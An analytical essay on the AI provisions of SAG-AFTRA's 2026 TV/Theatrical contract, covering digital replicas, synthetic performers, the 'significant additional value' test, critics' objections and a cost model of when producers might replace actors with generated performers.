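The two sides agreed to a four-year contract. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), an issue of the union's magazine, says that the studios proposed the longer term and that the union agreed only after they "made it worthwhile to members". It does not say which concession persuaded the union. It was plausibly the pension terms, since the deal included a long-sought merger of the union's two pension plans and the studios agreed to raise their contributions to the combined plan by 1% (Miami Herald, 2026). The directors'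 union also accepted a four-year term (DGA, 2026).

Crabtree-Ireland told AFP that the studios "came to the table with a different perspective" (*Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, 2026). He thought the 2023 strikes, though painful, had helped to reset relations, and he described the talks as more collaborative, with more creativity on both sides. New leadership at the AMPTP may have helped. Greg Hessinger had replaced Carol Lombardini as its head in 2025, and Bleeding Cool said before the talks that the change could affect them.

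The studios described the result in similar terms. When the actors ratified their contract, the AMPTP praised the union's "genuine commitment to partnership" and spoke of "practical solutions", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. After the directors followed, the AMPTP (2026) said it was encouraged by the trust the negotiations had built. Both sides had just avoided a strike and had good reason to be polite, so these remarks are weak evidence of how the studios' thinking on AI had changed. The money and the new arbitration terms are better evidence that the studios wanted a deal.

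The longer term is in tension with the studios' argument against the fee. If the industry should wait for real cases before writing firm rules, frequent negotiations are useful, but the studios had asked for fewer of them. Insiders on both sides told TheWrap before the talks that a longer contract would probably need some provision for more frequent discussions of AI. A three-year contract would have let the union negotiate over a fee again in 2029, backed by the threat of a strike. Under the four-year contract, it has to wait until 2030, even if synthetics become common long before then.

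## What the 2026 contracts say about AI

SAG-AFTRA's new TV/Theatrical contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members approved it by 91.42% to 8.58% on a turnout of 19.25%, according to SAG-AFTRA News' *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026), so about 18% of eligible members voted for it. The vote also covered pay and pensions, so the margin is weak evidence of what members thought about the AI terms.

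Most of those terms amend clauses from the last contract, whose full text is in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023). The 2026 terms here come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), an excerpt from the 18-page summary of the deal. The binding wording is in the new memorandum, and a summary can leave out words that matter, as the union's summary of the commercials contract did.

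The replica rules cover voices as well as faces. Voice actors in television animation also have separate agreements, which gave them some additional rights, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Principal Performer Basics* (2024). Members ratified new versions of those agreements in October 2026.

### Replicas made without a scan

Under the 2023 contract, a replica was "employment-based" if the producer made it in connection with an actor's job on a film or series, to show the actor in footage or sound the actor had not performed. The definition also required the actor's "physical participation", usually a scan. A replica was "independently created" if viewers could recognise a real performer in it, it played a character, and the producer had not hired that performer for the role.

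If a producer used a film's footage to generate a new scene of an actor who was never scanned, neither definition covered the replica. It was not employment-based, because she took no part in making it, and it was not independently created, because the producer had hired her for the role. A separate clause required consent for altering a recorded performance but set no payment.

The union seems to have read the contract more broadly. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Digital Replicas* (2024) told members that they "might be asked to participate" in making an employment-based replica, which suggests that a producer could also make one without them. But the memorandum listed participation as a requirement, and a producer could have relied on that wording.

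The 2026 contract settles the point in the actors' favour by treating a replica made from the film's own footage as employment-based, with all the rules on consent and payment. The same applies to background actors (extras). This may prove the most useful of the replica changes, because a producer with a good video generator has little need to scan anyone.

The 2023 terms already gave background actors some protection. A producer may not use a background actor's replica to avoid hiring that person, or use replicas to fill the number of extras per scene that the union contract covers. The clause does not protect extras' jobs beyond that number. It also exempts "tiling", in which a producer copies part of a filmed crowd to fill more of the frame.

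If a producer alters an extra's lips so that the extra appears to speak a line of dialogue, the extra earns a day performer's pay. In the first year of the new contract, that is $1,283 instead of $231, according to the AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026).

### Changes that need no consent

Producers do not always need an actor's consent to use a replica or alter a performance. The 2023 contract waived consent where the footage or sound "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", but it did not specify which script. A producer could have filmed a scene in which a detective refuses a bribe, rewritten it so he accepts, altered the actor's lips and voice to match, and argued that the result was as scripted.

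In the 2026 contract, "scripted" refers only to a script the actor received by the last day they performed the scene. The detective's producer would now have to ask for the actor's consent. But the summary does not define "substantially", so the two sides could still disagree about a smaller rewrite.

Several other exceptions seem to remain. The 2023 contract lets producers alter a performance without consent for purposes such as wardrobe, continuity, noise reduction and "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". A producer could try to justify many changes as dialogue adjustments, and the summary lists no change to that exception. Producers may also change dialogue to sell a film in a particular market, for example by removing talk of a plane crash from the version shown on flights.

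The same list included dubbing. A producer could use AI to make an actor appear to speak Spanish or Japanese, in a copy of the actor's voice, without the actor's consent. The 2026 contract requires consent for this, but only for films and series that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027. A producer can dub a film that starts shooting in June 2027 this way without the cast's consent, even years later.

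The summary lists no separate fee for dubbing, but an actor who can refuse can ask for payment as a condition of agreeing. The right to refuse belongs to the on-screen actor, and the clause gives no say to the foreign-language actor who would otherwise have recorded the part.

### Minimum pay for independently created replicas

The 2023 contract set no minimum fee for an independently created replica and gave the actor no right to residuals. The actor and producer negotiated the price, and the producer had to make benefit-plan contributions on whatever it paid. This suited stars, who can demand high fees, but an unknown actor might have accepted very little.

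The minimum is now a day performer's pay, which is $1,283 in the first year and rises to $1,402 in the last. The actor also receives residuals if a human giving the same performance would have earned them.

It is less clear how the minimum applies to a long performance. Pay for an employment-based replica generally depends on the number of days the actor would have worked. For an independently created replica, the day rate is the minimum for its "use", according to the summary. If the replica's performance would have taken an actor ten days, the minimum could be $1,283 or $12,830, depending on what counts as a use under the memorandum.

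The summary also describes independently created replicas as ones that the producer did not make, such as a replica the actor already had. The 2023 definition depends on whether the producer hired the actor for the role, regardless of who made the replica. It therefore covers more cases, including a studio that generates an actor's likeness itself. The summary does not list a narrower definition among the changes, so its wording is probably shorthand.

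### Scans, strikes and stored replicas

An actor has the right to refuse a scan, but the producer can then refuse to hire them, as SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2024) warned members. The union presented the 2023 rules as an improvement because producers had already been making scans a condition of employment, often without telling actors until they were on set. Producers now have to give notice, normally 48 hours ahead.

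The 2026 contract adds that a producer must have an "articulable business reason" for requesting a scan. This should make it harder to scan a whole cast just in case the scans prove useful. But the producer does not have to volunteer its reason when hiring an actor, so the actor will probably have to ask. The requirement also covers only scans, so it does not apply to a producer that works from footage instead.

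A clause outside the AI section allows producers to use audition recordings, including those that actors film at home, only for casting. A producer that built a replica from an audition tape would appear to break that rule.

The 2023 replica clauses did not mention strikes. Under the 2026 terms, a producer may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* described this as a ban on using replicas to replace performers during a strike. That is the main effect, but a studio could still make changes that need no consent, such as correcting continuity in scenes it had already shot.

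One clause bars producers from using a child performer's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. Another bars them from using a performer's fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for anything unrelated to the production, except security devices such as a fingerprint lock on a studio door. The biometric clause does not list faces or voices, which the replica rules cover.

The remaining changes apply to replicas after they are made. The employer owns the replica, according to the union's 2024 guide for principal performers, but still needs the actor's consent to use it and usually has to pay again. Producers must now restrict access to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent theft or copying.

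A small production company might make replicas for one film and then sell its assets to a buyer that has no agreement with the union. Under the new contract, the original producer remains responsible for how the buyer treats the replicas unless the buyer agrees in writing to follow the replica rules, including arbitration, and the union approves the buyer's finances. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot unreasonably refuse.

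Under the 2023 contract, replica disputes go to arbitration, where an actor whose rights were violated can win only monetary damages. The arbitrator cannot order the producer to cut a scene. The summary reports no change to that limit.

### What counts as a synthetic

The 2026 contract shortens the term "synthetic performer" to "synthetic". That fits Duncan Crabtree-Ireland's objection to giving software a human job title. The definition has five parts, and a figure must meet all of them:

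| Part of the definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The producer created the figure with generative AI | Figures made with conventional computer effects |
| The producer hired no human performer for the role | A digital character based on an actor's filmed movements |
| The figure is meant to look like a human performer, and does | Cartoons, robots and talking animals |
| Viewers cannot recognise it as a particular performer | Digital replicas |
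| No human provides its voice | A generated face and body with an actor's voice |

The voice requirement gives producers an obvious way around the rules. A studio could generate a character's face, body and movements, then hire an actor for one day to record the lines, when the role might otherwise have provided weeks of work. Under the definition, that character would not be a synthetic, so the studio would not have to notify the union under this clause.

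The rules also apply only when a synthetic performer plays a human character that a human would otherwise have played. The 2023 contract exempted the non-human characters that producers have long created without actors.

The 2023 rule on prompting a generator with a named actor's features also seems to remain in force, since the summary lists no change to it. Under that rule, the producer must bargain with the actor but doesn't have to discuss the matter further with the union. The text refers to using the performer's name, so a producer that uploaded an unlabelled photograph instead could argue that the rule didn't apply.

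### The test of "significant additional value"

The 2023 contract required producers to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". SAG-AFTRA told members at the time that "consideration" was broader than pay, so the union could presumably have asked a producer to hire a human in another role, for example. But the producer did not have to justify its choice.

The studios have now accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agreed that human performers will continue to do the work the contract covers. TheWrap quoted them as promising to use union performers "overwhelmingly", a word that does not appear in the agents' excerpt. Neither version sets a number or percentage, so it would be hard to prove that a studio broke the promise by using one synthetic performer.

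The studios also state that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or series. The union can take a producer to arbitration for violating any of the new commitments, so this statement has more force than most statements of intention, which are normally difficult to enforce.

The contract does not define "significant additional value", according to insiders who spoke to TheWrap. The phrase refers to value for the film, which favours artistic reasons over financial ones. A producer might argue that the money saved on actors paid for a better film. An arbitrator could accept this, but if saving money were enough, almost any synthetic performer would meet the standard.

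The contract requires the producer to show that the synthetic adds significant value over both a human performing in person and a digital replica. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that if a studio said a scene was too dangerous for an actor, the union would ask why it could not use a replica of a union member. A replica would avoid the physical danger just as a synthetic would, and the member would have to consent and be paid.

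Danger and physical impossibility are therefore poor justifications for using a synthetic. A studio might do better to argue that the story needs a face no viewer has seen, though casting directors have long met that need by hiring unknown actors. Crabtree-Ireland suggested another case, a character who is artificial in the story. Such a character may not count as a human role, in which case the test would not apply.

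The studio must follow a fixed schedule of notice and bargaining. Crabtree-Ireland told the America's Work Force Union Podcast that the bargaining window was about 26 days. TheWrap reported that he expected the process to take roughly a month, including possible arbitration. The one-month estimate probably covers only the bargaining, unless arbitration takes less than a week.

The union has no veto at the end of this period. Crabtree-Ireland said a studio can go ahead without an agreement and risk arbitration. The union can then seek damages that will "not necessarily be limited to" what a human would have earned in the role. The podcast's write-up called these "potentially unlimited damages", which is stronger than the summary's wording. An arbitrator may award more than the lost wage, but the contract does not guarantee this, and the union would still have to justify the amount.

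The wording matters because scale pay is small beside a studio's budget. An actor hired by the week earns at least $4,456 a week in the first year of the contract. If damages were capped at that amount, a studio could treat them as an ordinary production cost.

The 2023 contract also required each producer to meet the union at least twice a year, if the union asked, to review the producer's current and planned use of generative AI. The two sides also agreed to start negotiating the generative AI clauses six months before the contract expired, which would have been around the end of 2025. The summary does not mention either provision. In 2023, the parties left in force any terms they had not amended. If they did the same in 2026, the union can still ask for the meetings about AI use during the four-year term.

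### If a studio made the Cruise–Pitt fight

Suppose a studio bound by the contract wants a fight like the one in Ruairi Robinson's video for a feature film. It has not hired Tom Cruise or Brad Pitt but plans to generate both as rival soldiers on a ruined bridge.

The Cruise and Pitt figures would be independently created replicas because viewers would recognise both men, the figures would be playing characters, and the studio would have employed neither actor. The studio would need each man's signed consent to use his likeness.

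The studio would also have to agree on a fee with each actor. The combined minimum would be $2,566 for a day's performance in the first year of the contract, plus benefit contributions and any residuals, though stars of their standing would ask for far more.

If the figures are instead supposed to be Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt themselves, the union's AI rules would seem not to cover them. The 2023 definition of an independently created replica requires it to perform "in the role of a character" and not as the actual person. Two recognisable stars could not be synthetics either. Cruise and Pitt would then have to rely on laws such as the right of publicity.

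A studio could also invoke the contract's First Amendment exception, even if both figures had fictional names. That defence would suit a joke like Robinson's better than a conventional thriller that used the two actors' faces to sell tickets.

The two men might have weaker rights under the contract if the studio had hired them for the film. A replica for the fight would then be employment-based, even if the studio made it from ordinary footage. The studio would normally need their consent for new material that departed from the script and would pay them for the days they would otherwise have worked. But the 2023 contract requires no extra payment to actors employed under Schedule F, which covers highly paid film actors. It also exempts the customary use of digital technology for stunts that would seriously endanger a person's life or health, which might include a fight on a collapsing bridge.

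The studio might also film two stunt performers and replace their faces, as Aron Peterson suspected the clip's creator had done. Each performer would earn at least $1,283 a day, and the studio would still need consent from Cruise and Pitt.

### The same fight with invented faces

If the studio kept the bridge, the soldiers and the choreography but generated two men nobody could recognise, and their voices, both men would be synthetics. They would be playing human roles for which the studio would otherwise have needed actors.

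No performer would have to consent, but the studio would have to notify SAG-AFTRA and explain what the two figures added that neither actors nor replicas of actors could provide. If the studio argued that the fight was too dangerous, the union could suggest scanning two willing members and using their replicas. The union would probably respond to an argument that the scene would be cheaper by saying that saving the studio money doesn't add value to the film.

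The contract sets no price for the two figures. The studio and the union might agree on a payment or on work for human actors elsewhere in the production, or they might reach no agreement. If the studio released the film without an agreement and an arbitrator found that it had violated the contract, the studio could owe more than two actors would have earned, but it would not have to withdraw the film.

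Small changes to the production could take the soldiers outside these rules. If the studio hired two actors to record the dialogue, the soldiers would no longer meet the definition of synthetics. If it filmed two stunt performers and replaced their faces with invented ones, it could argue that it had hired humans for the roles. The union might reply that the stunt performers supplied only the movements and that no actor played either character. If the studio typed in Cruise's name and asked for his eyes, and viewers could recognise them, it would have to bargain with Cruise instead of the union.

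### Reported demands and results

With the 2026 proposals still confidential, a comparison has to rely on press reports and on the union's known demands from 2023.

| Reported or expected demand | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The union: a fee that would make a synthetic cost as much as an actor | No fee. A producer must show significant additional value, notify the union and bargain, and may face arbitration |
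| The union, in 2023: approval before a studio casts a synthetic in an actor's place | No right of approval |
| The union: tighter limits on replicas as well as synthetics | Minimum pay and residuals for independently created replicas, protection for replicas made without a scan, and later a right to refuse AI dubbing |
| The union: payment when performances train AI models | Notice and discussion of some training licences, but no guaranteed payment |
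| The studios: a five-year contract | A four-year contract |

The union did better on replicas than on synthetics. It won specific replica rights that an individual actor can use, including a minimum fee in dollars. Its gain on synthetics was a stronger bargaining position, whose value will depend on how arbitrators interpret an undefined phrase.

Crabtree-Ireland said the negotiators had "achieved even more than we expected", according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The article also reports that meetings with members produced "a very long list of proposals", and that Sean Astin insisted the studios give sound reasons for rejecting any of them. Members who did not attend the negotiations cannot check how many of the AI proposals the studios rejected, or what reasons they gave.

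## Critics who want a ban and critics who think limits will fail

Some critics doubt that SAG-AFTRA's limits on synthetics will work. Some of them, including actors and labour writers, think the union should have kept synthetics out of films and series altogether. Others think any contract will fail to limit the technology, or that nobody should try to limit it.

### The case for a ban

Welk writes in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* that some actors will regard anything short of an outright ban as a failure by their union. Reports on the 2026 vote rarely name these actors. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* mentions people in the union who warned that studios would face little constraint and argued for tighter limits. RedShark News reported that critics inside the union found the "significant additional value" standard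 too vague and expected studios to test its limits.

Peter Antico, the most visible named opponent of the deal, campaigned against the pension merger rather than over AI. A former candidate for secretary-treasurer, he called the merger a "recipe for disaster". A handful of national board members also objected to the merger, but the board backed the deal with 89% in favor.

Justine Bateman, the actor and film-maker who advised the union on AI during the 2023 strike, is still the best source for a named performer's case against the AI terms. In November 2023 she told an Axios conference that AI was "about money. It's about greed", according to Axios' *Justine Bateman says generative AI has no place in entertainment* (2023). The union announced its settlement with the studios shortly afterwards. Bateman wrote that she could not understand why a union of human actors would approve of their replacement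 by "an AI object". She compared it to the union "giving a thumbs-up for studios/streamers using non-union actors", as Hyperallergic's *AI Protections Prove Polarizing Among SAG Members* reported.

The comparison is good because unions exist partly to stop employers from bringing in cheaper people on worse terms, and a synthetic costs even less and will never strike. Bateman was writing about the 2023 contract, but her objection applies at least as well to the 2026 one, because the new terms describe when a synthetic may take a human role. A studio that follows the procedure can claim that its synthetic meets union rules.

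The union answered in 2023 that studios had been free to use synthetics without telling anyone, and would have stayed free to do so if the contract had not mentioned them. It was right that studios already had this freedom, and the contract took some of it away. Bateman's worry would prove correct only if arbitrators read the 2026 test so loosely that it stopped few synthetics while making them respectable.

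The World Socialist Web Site's *Vote NO on the SAG-AFTRA tentative agreement* (2026), published as the ballots went out, called for the largest possible "no" vote and a strike. It argued that the actors' and writers' contracts "normalize AI usage under regulated conditions" when they should have prohibited the use of AI against workers. The site is openly partisan. In February, before there were any terms to judge, its article *SAG-AFTRA negotiations begin* (Hong, 2026) had already said that nothing good could come of talks behind closed doors.

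The site does not want to get rid of AI either. It calls the technology revolutionary and thinks it could shorten working hours and encourage "an explosion of creativity" if working people owned it. Such ownership is a more radical demand than a ban, and no studio could grant it in a contract with actors.

Hong's strongest criticism is that a right of consent "essentially leaves the individual worker to negotiate alone with management". The union acknowledges in its own guidance that a producer may turn away an actor who refuses a scan, which supports Hong's point. Sara Cravens, a voice actor, similarly warned in 2023 that producers might discriminate in hiring based on who consented to a replica.

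But this is an objection to the rules on replicas. A ban on synthetics would not help an actor who has to choose between a scan and a job. It might increase the pressure to accept the scan, because replicas would then be the only AI performers a studio could use. Critics who want to protect that actor would need a rule that stopped producers from making consent a condition of hiring.

### The four-year term

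The World Socialist Web Site considered the contract's length the union's biggest concession. It argued that the union had given up the threat of a strike during the years when it expected AI's replacement of actors to peak. Less partisan critics made the same complaint, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*.

Netflix Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Leaders Defend Four-Year Contract Amid AI Concerns* (2026) quotes Duncan Crabtree-Ireland telling The Hollywood Reporter that the AI terms had to leave the negotiators confident that members "would be well cared for during a four-year term". He also pointed to residuals and pension money, and said the union had not committed to four-year contracts in future.

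That much confidence about AI until mid-2030 is hard to justify. Only three months earlier, the Cruise–Pitt clip had startled people who worked in film. The union can take disputes to arbitration in the meantime, but an arbitrator can only apply the agreed terms, even if they turn out to be too weak.

### Whether the union could have won a ban

In May, TheWrap itself judged an outright ban "impossible for any union to negotiate". The union's leaders have made narrower claims.

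In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, written for members considering the 2023 deal, SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that some members had taken the idea of banning AI to the picket lines. The union said its own aim had been "to put guardrails around AI, not wholly ban it".

The union also gave a legal reason. Federal labour law makes wages, hours and working conditions mandatory subjects of bargaining, while other subjects are discussed only if both sides agree. AI involves both kinds, and the union thought the line between them was unclear.

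This is a fair argument against demanding a ban on all AI, which would cover editing, effects and other work that actors do not do. It is weaker against a ban on casting synthetics in human roles, because few things affect an actor's working conditions more than whether a person or a program gets the part. The union maintains that a producer's use of a replica is a mandatory subject of bargaining, and it would be odd to take a different view of synthetics.

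The leaders also argue, as Crabtree-Ireland did again in 2026, that a ban would not bind companies outside the contract. That is true, but it is also true of minimum pay, and the union keeps minimum pay even though producers elsewhere ignore it. Because a ban would bind only the studios under contract, it would put them at a disadvantage, and they would want a great deal in exchange for it.

The directors' 2023 contract also suggests that "impossible" is too strong. According to RedShark News, it was the first in Hollywood to explicitly bar studios from handing directors' creative work to generative AI. But the studios gave up far smaller savings than they would by agreeing to similar limits for performers, because a film usually has one director and may have hundreds of performers.

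A simpler explanation for the lack of a ban is that the union was not strong enough to win one without sacrifices its members would refuse to make. In 2023 it struck for 118 days and did not win even the right to approve synthetic performers. A ban in 2026 would probably have required another long strike, which might have failed.

Crabtree-Ireland argues that the union still got most of the benefit of a ban. He told AFP that the new process was not quite "a complete prohibition" but "a very strong disincentive". On the America's Work Force Union Podcast, he compared the change to a door that had been wide open and was now open only a crack, with a doorstop against it.

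He even sees an advantage in the vagueness that critics complain about. A company that uses a synthetic performer does not know how an arbitrator will rule, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent", he told TheWrap. It may well deter a cautious studio with a release date to meet. But the union faces the same uncertainty, and an early defeat in arbitration could show every other studio how to pass the test.

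### What the low turnout can show

Fewer than one in five eligible members voted on the 2026 contract, which RedShark News thought left the strength of the union's mandate open to question. Hong put turnout for the 2023 contract at 38%, and DLA Piper's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA collective bargaining agreement* (2023) reports that 78.33% of voters approved it. Multiplying turnout by the share of "no" votes shows that about 8% of members voted against the 2023 contract and under 2% of eligible members voted against the 2026 contract.

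Active opposition therefore shrank considerably between the two votes, even though AI had improved a great deal. Anyone who badly wanted a ban had three weeks to vote "no", so the drop is reasonable evidence that the critics failed to organise many people.

The comparison with 2023 has a flaw, because someone tried to use AI to sway that vote. Crabtree-Ireland told the America's Work Force Union Podcast that a deepfake video showed him making false statements about the contract, apparently to persuade members to reject it. He learned of it when people he knew asked why he had made it. Tens of thousands saw the video before Instagram removed it five days later. The video's effect on the vote is unknown.

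The 2026 turnout cannot show the views of the four-fifths of members who did not vote. Dalton (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers* that everyone expected ratification and that a walkout never seemed likely. Members who were content with the contract and members who were resigned to it therefore had equally little reason to vote.

A "yes" vote is also poor evidence that a member liked the AI terms, because the ballot did not offer a ban. Fortune (2023) noted that rejecting the 2023 deal would have sent the negotiators back to the table, with another strike possible. A member facing a similar choice in 2026 could have wanted a ban and still voted yes for the pension and a few more years of steady work. Only a separate poll could show how many members did so.

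### "It's likely over for us"

Rhett Reese, the *Deadpool* screenwriter, summed up the other kind of criticism when he reposted the Cruise–Pitt clip and wrote, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." He predicted that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film "indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases".

*It's over for Hollywood* (2026), an opinion column in The Observer, a student newspaper at Notre Dame, predicted that lawsuits and institutional inertia would delay the technology a little but that "the dam will eventually break".

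Reese thinks actors and writers are likely to lose, but he does not think they should. After several people replied to his post, he said he was "not at all excited" about AI in creative work and was terrified, according to mxdwn. "So many people I love are facing the loss of careers they love," he wrote, adding that he was at risk himself.

If Reese is right, the union has a bigger problem than studios that bend the rules, because a lone film-maker who hires nobody has no contract to break. But his forecast gives the studios no reason to stop observing their contracts. Even if outsiders make films without actors, a contract can still govern the companies that employ actors, as long as those companies have an audience. To show that limits are pointless, a critic would also have to argue that outsiders will take so much of the audience that the studios must copy them or close.

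Ruairi Robinson, who made the clip, took a less clear position. In a post reproduced by TechSpot, he joked that if the people who say Hollywood is "cooked" (finished) are right, then maybe those people "are cooked too idk". The joke mocked the enthusiasts as much as the studios. He later conceded to The Times that Hollywood had taken it as a warning.

TechSpot also reproduced a post from an enthusiast who had generated a single shampoo advertisement from a one-line prompt and concluded from that that 90% of advertising agencies would be out of business by the end of 2026.

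People who agree with Reese, Robinson or the enthusiasts often conflate three claims: that AI performers will be good enough to replace human ones, that audiences will accept them, and that restricting them is wrong. Reese holds something like the first claim but shows no sign of holding the third.

### Whether AI performers will be good enough

Reviewers disagreed about the quality of the Cruise–Pitt clip. RTÉ thought cinema-goers who saw it among the trailers could have taken it for a real film. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database called it a drastic improvement on earlier AI video. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope*, found Robinson's clips much more impressive than those from rival software and praised how the figures moved, but the headline still called the results "slop". The A.V. Club ran a blunter headline, *Deadpool & Wolverine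 writer thinks Hollywood's "over" after seeing another crappy AI video*.

Kotaku reported that Aron Peterson had found matching stunt footage, which weakens the clip as evidence. If two stuntmen performed the fight, the movement that impressed reviewers came partly from human performers.

The clip also shows less about synthetic performers than about replicas of real ones. Viewers have watched Tom Cruise for four decades, and their feelings about him carry over to a copy. They have no such feelings about an invented face, which would have to hold their interest through two hours of close-ups and dialogue. When it was released, Seedance 2.0 could generate 15 seconds of video at a time.

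None of this should comfort actors much. The software kept improving between 2023 and 2026 and will probably keep improving until 2030, so doubts about a model released in February 2026 are a poor guide to the last years of the contract. The quality required also depends on the role. A synthetic performer that could never play the lead may be good enough to play a waiter in the background for two seconds. If so, the technology will be able to replace the lowest-paid performers well before it can replace the stars.

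### Whether audiences will accept them

SAG-AFTRA said that, "from what we've seen", audiences had no interest in characters like Tilly Norwood, according to the text on Pixelated Geek. It was right to qualify this claim, because the evidence is thin.

Luminate found more than twice as many uncomfortable viewers as comfortable ones, which helps the union's case. But people often watch things that make them uncomfortable. A viewer might dislike the idea of synthetic actors and still finish a good thriller with three of them in small parts. Asking viewers whether they would cancel a subscription or skip a particular film would better show what a studio could lose.

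The Cruise–Pitt clip's popularity is also weak evidence for the other side. IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt* described fans who kept clicking, "mesmerised, thrilled, and just a little terrified". But they were watching a free 15-second joke, which doesn't show that they would pay for a feature film.

Public dislike of synthetic performers can protect actors only if viewers know when studios are using them. Robinson alleged that streamers were "not disclosing their AI use in shows you are already watching", according to The A.V. Club. Netflix's letter to investors that July suggests he was right about how common AI had become, though it did not mention synthetic actors.

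### Whether restricting them is wrong

Eline Van der Velden defended Tilly Norwood by calling AI a new paintbrush. The comparison implies that a synthetic performer is its designers' work of art, and that limiting it limits them. It describes the designers' side well enough, but it leaves out the actor who might otherwise have played the part.

A better argument is that AI could widen access to film-making. A director with a few thousand dollars cannot hire a crowd or stage a battle, but software that generates both could let that director make a film that would otherwise not exist. Extras would lose no work, because nobody could have afforded to shoot the film without the software. Ted Sarandos of Netflix made a similar argument about the collapsing building in *El Eternauta*, though it is more persuasive from someone without Netflix's budget.

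The argument is weaker for productions with bigger budgets. Kevin O'Leary, the *Shark Tank* investor, promoted AI extras in October 2025, saying they could save millions of dollars, according to Duke University. He was publicising *Marty Supreme*, in which he had his first acting role. A production that can save millions on extras can afford to pay them, and the saving comes out of their wages. Its backers may spend the money on another film, as Sarandos expects Netflix to do, but the extras have no guarantee of work on it.

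Access also gives nobody a reason to copy a real person without asking. Robinson could not have afforded Cruise and Pitt, but neither man owed him a performance. (Free-speech objections to likeness laws are a separate matter.)

The union contract has little effect on the film-makers for whom the access argument is strongest. Someone who works alone or with friends and hasn't signed it can generate as many synthetic performers as they like. The rules start to matter when a small producer signs with the union to hire a few professional actors and wants to generate the rest of the cast with software.

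That producer then faces the same bargaining and possible arbitration as a studio, but without a studio's lawyers, and might drop the idea. The producer could argue that the synthetics add significant value because the film could not exist without them, but under the contract an arbitrator would decide whether that counts. A fee equal to an actor's wage would have been even harder on such a film, because the producer would have had to pay for actors they could never have afforded to hire. An exemption for very low budgets would solve most of this, if the union could stop larger companies from splitting their productions to qualify.

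## Will the 2026 rules keep human actors in work?

SAG-AFTRA's leaders predict that the contract will confine synthetics to a small number of edge cases, RedShark News (2026) reported. A fee would have added directly to a producer's costs, whereas the agreed clause exposes producers to legal bills, lost time and possible damages. Its effect therefore depends on how these compare with what a producer saves by not hiring an actor.

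### The cost of a five-day role

A day performer earns at least $1,283 a day in the contract's first year, according to the AMPTP rate sheet, so a small speaking part that needs five days of filming costs $6,415 at the minimum rate. Since 6 September 2026, producers have also paid 22% of a principal performer's earnings into the pension and health plans, according to SAGindie's guide for independent film-makers, *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026). That adds $1,411, so the total cost of the actor, W, is $7,826.

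This figure leaves out residuals, which depend on how the film sells. Otherwise it is somewhat high, because a producer who books the actor for a whole week can instead pay the weekly minimum of $4,456, or $5,436 with contributions.

If an AI version of the part costs $1,000 to make (c) and viewers like it as much as they would have liked the actor, the producer saves W − c, or $6,826, without any rules. Both assumptions favour the AI version.

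A fee equal to W eliminates that saving. The synthetic now costs $8,826, $1,000 more than the actor. Even if the software were free, the synthetic would cost as much as the actor because the producer would still have to pay the fee.

A synthetic performer can still be cheaper when the actor has to travel. On location, the contract's meal allowance is $75 a day, and the producer may also have to pay for a flight and a hotel. If travel and meals came to $2,000, the actor would cost $9,826, which is $1,000 more than the synthetic with the fee. A fee equal to the actor's pay would therefore protect an actor who drives to a studio in Los Angeles better than one who flies to a distant set. A fee of one and a half times the actor's pay, similar to the fixed payment in the commercials contract, would cover the $1,000 difference.

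### The producer's gamble under the clause

Under the 2026 contract, the producer keeps the saving but has to notify the union, bargain with it and perhaps defend the decision before an arbitrator. Call the cost of that process, including any delay, K. Call the damages D, and the chance that the union brings a case and wins it p. A producer who cares only about money will use the synthetic if:

W − c > K + p × D

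The contract does not fix the damages, D, so the table uses three levels. For each, it shows how likely defeat has to be before the gamble is no longer profitable. The legal costs are assumptions. At $500 an hour, $5,000 would buy ten hours of a lawyer's time and $50,000 would buy a hundred.

| Damages for each role | One role, no process costs | One role, $5,000 in process costs | Forty roles in one film, $50,000 in process costs |
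|---|---|---|---|
| The actor's cost, $7,826 | 87% | 23% | 71% |
| Twice the actor's cost | 44% | 12% | 36% |
| Five times the actor's cost | 17% | 5% | 14% |

If damages only match what the actor would have cost, and the process costs nothing, a producer with an even chance of losing still has a financial incentive to go ahead, because the expected damages are $3,913 and the saving is $6,826. Doubling the damages would raise the expected damages to $7,826, which is more than the saving.

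For a single small part, however, legal costs matter more than damages. A $5,000 legal bill before arbitration would use up nearly three-quarters of the saving from replacing the actor, and a $7,000 bill would use up all of it, so a sensible producer would hire the actor.

The protection is weaker when a producer replaces many actors at once, because one legal team can negotiate forty roles together. In the table, this lowers process costs from $5,000 to $1,250 a role. A fee for each synthetic performer would not have had this weakness. However, the union would have more reason to fight over forty roles than over one, and the producer would have to explain what each synthetic performer added to the film. Both would raise the producer's chance of losing, though nobody can yet estimate by how much.

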